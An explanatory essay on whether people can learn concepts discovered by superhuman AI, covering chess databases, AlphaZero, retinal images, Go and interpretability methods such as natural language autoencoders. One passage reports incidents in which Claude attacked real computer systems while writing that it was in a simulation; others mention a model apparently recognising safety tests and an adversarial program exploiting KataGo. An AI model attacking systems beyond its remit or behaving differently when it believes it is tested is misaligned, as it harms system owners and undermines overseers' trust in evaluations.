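Suppose five people take a course on a machine concept and none of them learns it. If four people in five would learn a learnable concept from this course, the five failures raise the probability of closure from 50 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. If only one person in fifty would, they raise it to about 53 per cent. Both figures assume that each person's chance of learning is independent of the others', which is rarely true, since everyone who hears a bad explanation will fail. Before drawing any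 conclusion from failures, an experimenter needs to know how well the same course works for concepts of similar difficulty that people are known to be able to learn. Even then, a failure is only evidence that the concept can't be learned by the methods she tried.

Experiments on animals raise the same problem. Chomsky's example is a rat that can't learn a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. He usually offers this as an illustration, without training records. To test it, you would need to show that the rat could keep count, because a rat that turns the wrong way at the thirteenth junction may only have lost its place. You could train other rats to turn at every third junction in an equally long maze. If they learned this while the first group kept failing, losing count would be a less likely explanation. A rat that succeeded in the prime-number maze might have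 memorised the turns, so you would also have to test it at junctions it had not reached in training, such as the seventeenth and nineteenth.

Many people who know what a prime number is would probably also fail the prime-number maze if they weren't told the rule. Nobody would conclude that they lack the concept, because they can show in other ways that they have it. Rats have never shown any sign of having it, in mazes or elsewhere, and that is a better reason to think they cannot learn it than repeated failure in the maze.

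## Attempts to teach people what superhuman systems know

The people in those experiments were learning things the experimenters already knew. People who want to teach knowledge from a superhuman program usually don't have that knowledge themselves, so they have to make lessons out of the program's answers and the numbers inside it. Chess players began trying to learn from such programs in the 1970s, and researchers have since given lessons to grandmasters and eye doctors.

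### Learning from a perfect list

In the mid-1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, started working out chess endgames backwards, as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases* recounts. His program first marked the positions that the attacker had already won. It then marked every position where the attacker could move to a marked position, and every position where all of the defender's moves led to marked positions. It repeated this until it found no new positions, which produced a list of every winning position and the number of moves each win takes. A player who could consult the list would be able to win from any position on it, but the list doesn't include reasons for the moves.

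In 1983 Thompson completed the list for a king and two bishops against a king and knight. Most experts had thought this ending was a draw, because Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position in 1851 in which the knight and king seemed able to hold out near a corner. The list showed that the bishops generally win, though a win can take 66 moves even with perfect play. (The rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins wouldn't count in a tournament.)

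John Roycroft, an endgame expert who had advised Thompson, set out to master the ending. Working with the AI researcher Donald Michie, he studied the database's play and tried to win with the bishops against its perfect defence. He described the attempt in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). After long study he could divide the win into phases and explain what each side was trying to do, but he still couldn't win reliably from the harder positions.

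This doesn't show that Roycroft failed to learn a machine concept, because nobody trained the database. It looks up whether each position is won or drawn, so its moves may not reflect any general distinction that a person could learn. Parts of the win may follow no rule much shorter than the full list of positions. If so, Roycroft failed because he would have had to remember too much.

People have done better when they only had to play well enough to win. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's database with a queen against a rook. Textbooks called this ending a fairly easy win, but the database defended in ways that human players didn't, often by moving the rook away from its king. Browne failed to win within 50 moves from a position that perfect play would win in 31. After a couple of weeks of study he tried again and captured the rook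 on the fiftieth move, though his play was still far from perfect.

Thompson released his lists for endings with up to five pieces on CDs from 1991, and John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, used them to write several books on endgames. Nunn looked for positions on which many others depend, such as those where either player would be worse off having to move. He also compared positions that differ by a single square, where one is a win and the other a draw. He could often explain the difference in ordinary chess terms, but sometimes he could only give the moves. His books are good evidence that a person can extract usable principles from a list that contains none, but weaker evidence about how much of the list such principles cover, because Nunn could choose which positions to explain.

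### How researchers found concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It can't store every position it might meet, so it has to rely on distinctions that carry over from one position to another. People are therefore more likely to find something general to learn in it than in Thompson's lists. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such distinctions in the program's internal activity and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

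Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on one. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with continuations it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activity, $v$, along which the chosen continuation always scores at least as high as the rejected one:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

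Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in the rejected one. The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which helps to leave out activity that has nothing to do with the choice. (A direction made up entirely of zeros would meet the conditions trivially, so it has to be excluded.)

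For example, suppose the activity at one step is $(4, 1, 6)$ in the chosen continuation and $(1, 1, 9)$ in the rejected one. The direction $(1, 0, 0)$ gives them scores of 4 and 1, so it meets the condition using only one entry. In practice, the direction had to meet the condition at every step and against several rejected continuations. When the point of a plan was to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

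To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where it chose a different move from an earlier version of itself. The earlier version was rated 75 points lower, so under the usual rating formula the later version should score about 61 per cent against it.

This procedure produced many candidates, but some were familiar ideas and others were patterns that fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated a candidate concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions, using the final version's moves as the answers, and tested it on others. The student often learned quickly, improving as much from a short course on a small set of positions as it would have from 10,000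 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. Describing the activity in one late layer took 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. A concept that passed was probably rare in the games grandmasters had played, but a grandmaster could still know an idea that hardly ever comes up in her games or that she usually rejects.

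### What the grandmasters learned

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, identifies the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, which illustrated three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, including the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which positions illustrated the same one.

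| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

A preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's second score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, which matches the preprint's figure. In both versions, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

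Since the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, one can work out how often luck alone would produce gains like these. Suppose that studying had no effect, and that the first grandmaster was always going to solve the same five of the 24 puzzles. The chance that all five would end up in the second phase is roughly

$$\binom{12}{5} \Big/ \binom{24}{5} = \frac{792}{42{,}504} \approx 0.019,$$

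or about one in fifty. The third grandmaster's improvement is much less impressive. If studying had no effect, luck would produce a second score at least that good about one time in three.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the changes vary enough that it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as a single observation. An average gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to come from luck, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the published figures.

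Even if the gains are real, the players may not have learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player will know that the answer is often a strange-looking move and may start looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players this strong already look for such moves.

The researchers could have tested this with a control group of other grandmasters, who would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen at random from its games and then taken the same final test. They did run this comparison with their student networks. Students that studied random positions improved much less than students that studied a concept's positions, which suggests that the choice of positions mattered. But the students that studied a concept's positions also did better on random positions, so at least some of what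 they learned wasn't specific to the concept.

The Lichess post raises another doubt. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour seems only to let Black move the pawn, but the pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king. That weakness is the only reason White can successfully give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

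Any grandmaster knows the idea of provoking a pawn to advance, but the player may have missed the sacrifice at the end of the line. The post argues that the players may often have had the relevant ideas and failed because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The preprint offers some support for this, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. These players had thought of the move but misjudged where it led.

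If the players mainly needed more calculation, they might have improved by spending longer on each puzzle, and the study would provide little evidence about new concepts. A better test would be to have the players sort unfamiliar positions by concept, without having to find the best move. One could then move a single piece in a position and ask them whether AlphaZero's plan would still work. A player who could do both would understand the concept.

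The researchers themselves might not pass. They describe the concept in the puzzle with the bishop as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, which could describe much of good chess. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common "from the perspective of AlphaZero". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards. She may therefore have learned from examples something that nobody could have explained to her.

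### Chosen because they could be taught

The study suggests that people can learn some concepts that a machine found first. It can't show whether people could learn the others, because the researchers selected only concepts that looked teachable. The first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

The rejection of 97.6 per cent of the candidates isn't evidence for closed concepts either. The journal article links that figure to the rule for choosing a student, which had to disagree with AlphaZero on more than four-fifths of a concept's positions. It doesn't report that a student tried and failed to learn each rejected candidate. Many candidates may also have been accidents of the search rather than anything AlphaZero uses. A direction that separates good continuations from bad ones in one position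 might not fit any other, in which case a student would have nothing to learn from it.

Passing the filter didn't guarantee that a person could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it had the same design as its teacher and had learned chess in the same way. Training also adjusted its weights directly. A grandmaster has a different kind of brain and has to learn by studying examples, so she might fail to learn something that the student picks up easily, or might learn something that it can't.

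The grandmasters' failure to improve on five of the concepts is weak evidence that any of them is closed, because each player had only about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Suppose that studying a concept doubles a player's chance of solving one of its puzzles, from 25 to 50 per cent. With four puzzles before and four after, the player would still show no improvement about 34 per cent of the time. If the grandmasters had learned all 13 concepts this well, we should expect four or five to show no improvement, which is consistent with the five observed. The result is equally compatible with the grandmasters having failed to learn some of the concepts, and only more puzzles could show which explanation is right.

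The search also covered only some of the concepts that AlphaZero might have. The researchers looked for concepts that correspond to a single direction, involve few of the network's units and explain a plan by themselves. They would have missed a concept with a more complicated shape, and might have missed one that appears only in combination with others. These concepts may be the hardest to teach. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and suggest giving players more time and letting them try moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies.

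### Male and female retinas

The researchers who taught people AlphaZero's concepts couldn't put those concepts into words, whereas researchers in Vancouver aimed to describe plainly whatever a network had detected.

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Neural networks are good at telling from these photographs whether a retina is a man's or a woman's. Doctors had never learned to do this, and most would have said that it couldn't be done. The comparison in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* includes a network trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, chosen at random, it would rank the man's as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time. This real case is much like the imaginary one of a model that could predict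 strokes from the retina.

Earlier studies had made heat maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect a network's answer. The maps tended to highlight the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But heat maps show only which areas affect the answer, not whether the disc's colour, size or shape matters.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used such pictures only as a source of guesses. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, and flipped every picture of a right eye so that left and right would look alike. After studying visualisations of how the network made its decisions, they wrote down 14 specific differences that might exist between men and women. They measured these in 100 new photographs, and nine turned out to differ significantly.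 When they measured the nine again in 400 more photographs, five held up:

- Men's retinas have a greater total length of blood vessels.
- The vessels have more branches.
- They also have more nodes, or junctions.
- Vessels cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina.
- The area around the optic disc is darker in men.

The second round of measurement was important because, with 14 differences tested, some were likely to appear by luck. Four of the nine that had looked promising disappeared when measured again.

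The researchers then gave a brief training session to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no expertise in eyes. Both groups were guessing before the training and were correct about 66 per cent of the time afterwards, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). So people learned to make a judgement that eye specialists had been unable to make, and the specialists' experience gave them no advantage in learning it.

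The trained people still missed much of what the best network can detect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* describes an earlier attempt to tell sex from features that researchers can measure in a photograph, such as the shape of the disc, the paths of the vessels and the colour of the retina. A statistical formula using these features scored 77.9 per cent on the ranking measure, against 97 per cent for the best network. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, those figures correspond to judging about 71 and 91 per cent of single photographs correctly. The studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but trained people, at 66 per cent, came fairly close to the formula, and both fell well short of the network. Ipek Oruç, who led the Vancouver study, thinks there are further differences that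 nobody has discovered yet.

The doctors in this study probably didn't learn a new concept. They already knew what men and women are, and what dark areas and branching vessels are. They learned that these features are related to sex, which was a new fact about eyes but probably not a difficult one once someone had pointed it out. We can't tell from the study whether the missing 25 percentage points come from many more facts of this kind, each too slight for a person to notice, or from some pattern that people have no concept for.

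The doctors may not have learned the network's own distinctions, either. Delavari and colleagues confirmed that the five differences exist in photographs of real eyes, but the network could rely on other differences that occur alongside them, just as one person might tell men from women by height and another by voice. One could test this by darkening the area around the disc in a photograph of a woman's eye and checking whether the network becomes more likely to classify it as male. If it doesn't, the network has helped the doctors learn a real difference between men's and women's eyes, but not one that it uses itself.

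### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo, an ancestor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game astonished him and the commentators because it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge at a stage when players were taught to prefer the third or fourth. Strong programs became freely available soon afterwards, and professionals began to study with them. Records of professional games go back decades, so play before and after this change can be compared, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

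Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better move. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after programs became superhuman. Players also departed more often from previously played sequences, and their new moves became better.

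These numbers are far larger than four grandmasters can provide, and the players were trying to win real games. But the players had been studying the same kind of program that judged their moves. A professional who memorised the openings it rated highest would get an excellent score for as long as the game followed them. Her moves might even count as new, since Shin and colleagues compared each game with earlier games between people, not with what players had seen on their computers.

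Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves by professional players from the years around the arrival of these programs, and found that players improved most in the early part of the game. Memorising openings would produce this pattern, because players can prepare for the first moves but not the fiftieth. Better understanding would also produce it, because players can calculate least in the early moves and depend most on general judgement.

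One opening shows how the two can come apart. For a long time teachers discouraged players from invading a corner at the start of a game, because the invader gains a little territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo's successors often invaded early anyway, and professionals copied them. A player can learn the usual moves by heart and get a good result every time her opponent also plays the usual moves. But if the opponent has three reasonable replies at each turn, ten replies allow for

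$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

different sequences, and she won't have memorised most of them. When her opponent chooses an unusual reply, she has to know what the invasion was for. She might realise, say, that a stone on the far side of the board makes the opponent's wall much less useful, and that without this stone she shouldn't have invaded at all. A player who only imitates the program will invade in both cases.

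Researchers could test for this difference by taking positions in which a fashionable move is right, adding or removing one distant stone so that the move becomes wrong, and asking professionals to choose a move in both versions, under a time limit and without a computer. They could also ask the players to predict how much the change would alter the program's estimate of who is winning. If the professionals had only memorised sequences, they would do well on the original positions and badly on the altered ones. Records of past games can't replace this test, because players seldom reach two positions that differ by only one stone.

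In one case, a person learned a concept that a machine had found first. In 2023, researchers reported that they had trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often fails to defend its stones when they form a ring. The method is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then slowly surround the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, studied the program's games until he understood the method, then beat a version of KataGo in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. Each game went differently, so memorising a sequence of moves couldn't have been enough. He had to recognise new chances to use the method and adapt it when KataGo replied in ways he hadn't seen. However, the concept can be explained in two sentences, and Pelrine could test his understanding by playing against KataGo.

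## Whether today's models hold concepts without a human counterpart

Go and chess players learned from the moves programs made. Researchers can also record a model's internal activity, alter it and see what changes. If a model uses distinctions that people lack, they should appear in that activity.

### How to recognise a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation:

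- Researchers can find the same internal pattern repeatedly, across different texts.
- Changing the pattern changes what the model computes or does.
- Descriptions of the pattern stay weak or keep changing, although the pattern itself is stable.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activation space that is active on certain mathematical proofs, a few passages of music and some family arguments. Strengthening it changes the model's plans, and removing it makes the effect disappear. One researcher labels it "delayed resolution" and another "symmetry", but neither label lets them predict which other texts will activate it. This direction would be a candidate for a concept without a human counterpart.

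Almost any change to a model's activity can disturb its output, so the researchers would have to compare their direction with random directions of the same size and confirm the effect on texts they hadn't used in the search. They would also need the second sign, because Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which some internal patterns matched a readable property of the input but had little effect on the computation.

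Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case. They set out a research programme, and the examples in their catalogue, such as "echoid" and "symmetroid", are hypothetical. They also discuss incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, attacked real computer systems while writing that it was in a simulation, but they warn against taking these incidents as evidence of a xeno-representation.

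Even a confirmed case of such a concept might be easy for people to learn. Before 1900, some blood transfusions saved patients and others killed them. The difference was stable and had obvious effects, but nobody could describe it adequately until Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups, which students now learn about in an afternoon. A weak description of a machine concept may only mean that nobody has found a good one yet.

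### Halfway between love and Gödel's theorem

Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem says, roughly, that a consistent system of mathematics that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. People have no ready answer. In a model, though, each idea may correspond to a list of numbers, and one can mix two lists $z_A$ and $z_B$ in any proportion:

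$$z(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,z_A + \alpha\,z_B.$$

If the lists were $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the halfway point, at $\alpha = 1/2$, would be $(2, 1)$.

Every pair of points has a midpoint, so, as Pierucci and colleagues recognise, we learn nothing about the model from the existence of one between love and Gödel's theorem. That midpoint would be a machine concept only if the model drew a distinction there and used it.

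Models don't always preserve such midpoints. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic mixed the numbers that represent two countries and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the model's early layers, which are its first rounds of arithmetic, the activity reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was usually close to what one country or the other would have produced alone. Love and Gödel's theorem might behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model uses every point between two of its concepts.

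If a model did use the midpoint, people might be able to learn it. Pierucci and colleagues imagine researchers pushing a model gradually from love towards Gödel's theorem. The model's descriptions of relationships increasingly focus on consistency and limits, and then it refers to itself more often. A person can follow at least part of this. If a man promises his wife that he always keeps his promises, this will reassure her only if she already trusts him. Similarly, a system's proof of its own consistency wouldn't show that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. The idea that a source can't establish its own trustworthiness has no common name, but people can learn it in about a minute.

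Another example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. In a deceptive cadence, the chords seem to lead to the expected final chord but move to a different one. All these cases involve an expectation that someone has to revise, though the model might group them by something more specific. Musicians noticed part of the connection when they named the cadence "deceptive". A student could study more cases and try to work out what else they have in common.

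The echoid makes words that are far apart more likely to share a letter, which is a strange thing to track but can be described completely in one sentence. The symmetroid is a family of changes that leave most of the model's computation the same, and "no human concept explains" why they belong together. That people lack this concept is stipulated, so the example illustrates the kind of concept being sought but gives no reason to think that models contain one.

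### Turning activity into words and back

Measuring how much of a model's activity people can already describe requires a way to check the descriptions. Anthropic explains that nobody can check them directly, because nobody knows in advance what the activity encodes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) check a description by trying to rebuild the activity from it.

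They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one layer and one token, and writes a few short passages of English. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt list $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original list $h$. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

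$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activity over many texts. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$.

The method doesn't work if both copies start without any preparatory training, because the verbalizer writes nonsense. So the researchers first trained the copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each token. After this step, the score was usually about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

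Between 20 and 40 per cent of the variance is lost in translation into English and back. This isn't the percentage of the model's concepts that English fails to capture, because the variance a distinction accounts for may differ greatly from its effect on the model's answer.

The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's text kept mentioning Russian before anything in the message suggested it, which led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in its original language. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was going to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the verbalizer's text to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activity from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half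 the time, the rhyme changed to match the edit.

The text is much less reliable about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the passage, because they had no known answers for claims about the model's own thinking.

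Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activity, not that it describes the activity correctly. For example, the verbalizer often mentions testing when Claude is taking a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it did so less often when they made the test scenarios more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a pattern that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way.

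This objection matters for xeno-representations because the reconstructor began as a copy of the same model, so a few English words might be enough for it to rebuild a distinction that no human reader would get from them. Similarly, a wine taster can write to a colleague that a bottle is "like the one we had in Lyon, but greener", and the colleague will know exactly what she means, although a stranger who understands every word couldn't pick out the wine.

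Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer was using a hidden code. Rewording the text, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, so the verbalizer didn't seem to be using one. But the wine taster's note would also work in French, and a stranger reading it still wouldn't know what the wine tasted like. A high score therefore doesn't show that people can understand everything in the activity, nor does a low score show that something is beyond them.

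Some of the information that a model holds but doesn't express is familiar to humans. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests in which Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, judged a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions, the model answered more accurately from a few of the verbalizer's texts about its activity than from the original writing. The activity had evidently contained information about age, period and language that the model didn't fully use when asked directly.

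### The part a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the activity that can lead a model to say a particular word. They measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

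Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Since the final layer determines what the model writes, one can use $J_\ell$ to find a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

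In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced this activity with an equal amount along the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The direction for "orange" was active during the copying, though the model's output mentioned no fruit.

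In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at a time, and together they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity. Other results from the same study show why it would be wrong to conclude from this that at least nine-tenths of the model's thinking is beyond words.

The researchers recorded the activity that distinguished a request to talk about one concept from requests about a hundred others, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. When they used that part to try to make the model name a different item, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they used the much larger part outside, this happened in only 5 per cent. Both parts came from prompts about the same ordinary concept, so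 activity outside the J-space need not represent anything unfamiliar.

Grammar also lies largely outside the J-space. In one example, the model correctly continued a passage that called for the past tense, although "past" was never among the leading words in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared there as it read the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features extracted by a different method, and most of those outside the J-space tracked syntax or did routine bookkeeping.

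These features support many of the model's abilities. After the researchers suppressed the leading J-space directions, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but it did far worse at problems that required several steps of unspoken reasoning. In its summary, Anthropic lists fluent speech, simple facts and correct grammar among the abilities that don't require the J-space.

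One of the two methods leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the activity undescribed, and the other leaves more than 90 per cent. The results are compatible because a few short passages can express much more than a weighted list of single words, and the reconstructor can fill in a good deal by itself. The size of the remainder therefore depends strongly on the method used.

### What the remainder could be

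Some of what researchers cannot interpret in a model may be noise. Gurnee and colleagues report that even in the middle layers, the leading words sometimes make no sense to them, and they list errors from the averaging as one possible reason. If averaging errors are the cause, averaging over a different set of texts should change the pattern, and altering the pattern should have no consistent effect on the model's behaviour.

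The tools may also be too crude. The J-space has a direction for each token, so it can represent "prompt injection" (hiding instructions to a model in something it reads) only through the separate words "prompt" and "injection". A concept that takes a sentence to explain might show up as several loosely related words. Better methods should make such concepts readable.

A third possibility is that a feature which looks like one strange concept is really several ordinary ones. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose it fits three features into a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, a researcher who measures activity along the first feature's direction gets

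$$\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

instead of zero. With thousands of overlapping features, one direction might respond to French recipes, baseball scores and divorce law, though the model never treats them as a single category. Sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activity into a small number of features at a time, can often separate such mixtures. Someone who hadn't separated them might search for years for what recipes and divorces have in common.

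Finally, the remainder could contain alien concepts. To make a good case for one, researchers would need to find a stable pattern that affects the model's behaviour, stays unexplained even with better tools and doesn't separate into familiar parts. People would also have to fail to learn it from good teaching. No published candidate has passed all these tests. The other three explanations already have known examples, so they are more likely to account for any given piece of unexplained activity, though a few pieces could still be alien concepts.

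### When models agree with each other

If different models all arrived at the same concepts, people might arrive at them too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

One way to measure how similarly a vision model and a language model represent things uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption. If four of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the overlap is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap tended to grow as language models became more capable, though it reached only about 0.16 out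 of a possible 1. They left open whether this indicated strong or poor agreement.

Many other measures compare all the similarities at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such scores can rise just because the models are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. Suppose two small models score 0.30 and two large ones 0.50, but after shuffling they still score 0.28 and 0.48. Then the real agreement is slight in both pairs and hasn't grown with model size.

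After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on the overall measures disappeared. Different models still had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues propose the more modest "Aristotelian representation hypothesis" that models converge on these local relationships.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank kinds of agreement from weakest to strongest. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about one of the strongest kinds, but that its main evidence, the overlap of neighbours, is one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement about relationships from agreement about distances, and examines how far each extends beyond close neighbours.

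Even if models agreed perfectly with one another, people might not be able to understand their concepts. Two bats presumably have similar experiences of echolocation, but if Nagel is right that people can't imagine what it is like to be a bat, that similarity doesn't help us imagine it. Pierucci and colleagues likewise point out that models could share a distinction that people lack. They also mention a proposal that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If that is right, finding a feature in many models would be some evidence that it corresponds to a familiar concept, but we would still know little about the features that only one model has.

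Image recognition models sometimes agree with each other more than with people. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the mistakes that people and networks made on distorted pictures. Networks trained in quite different ways tended to get the same pictures wrong, while people got other pictures wrong. The gap was smaller for networks trained on much larger collections of pictures, which made more human-like mistakes.

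### Patterns in pictures that people don't notice

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published an experiment showing that networks can rely on patterns people don't notice. They took small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as dogs, cats and ships, and gave each one a new label at random. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then altered it so slightly that a person would still see a dog, but a trained network would classify it as a cat. To a person, the new labels would have looked like nonsense.

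A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. In another version, the researchers gave all the pictures of each kind the same wrong label, so that a network relying on what a person could see in them would learn the wrong answer. The new network still classified 44 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

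This is good evidence that networks use distinctions people had overlooked, but the obstacle may be eyesight rather than an inability to form the concept. Human eyes are also somewhat sensitive to these alterations. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. Neither picture looked like a cat, but slightly more often than chance, people chose the one that had been altered to make networks classify it as a cat.

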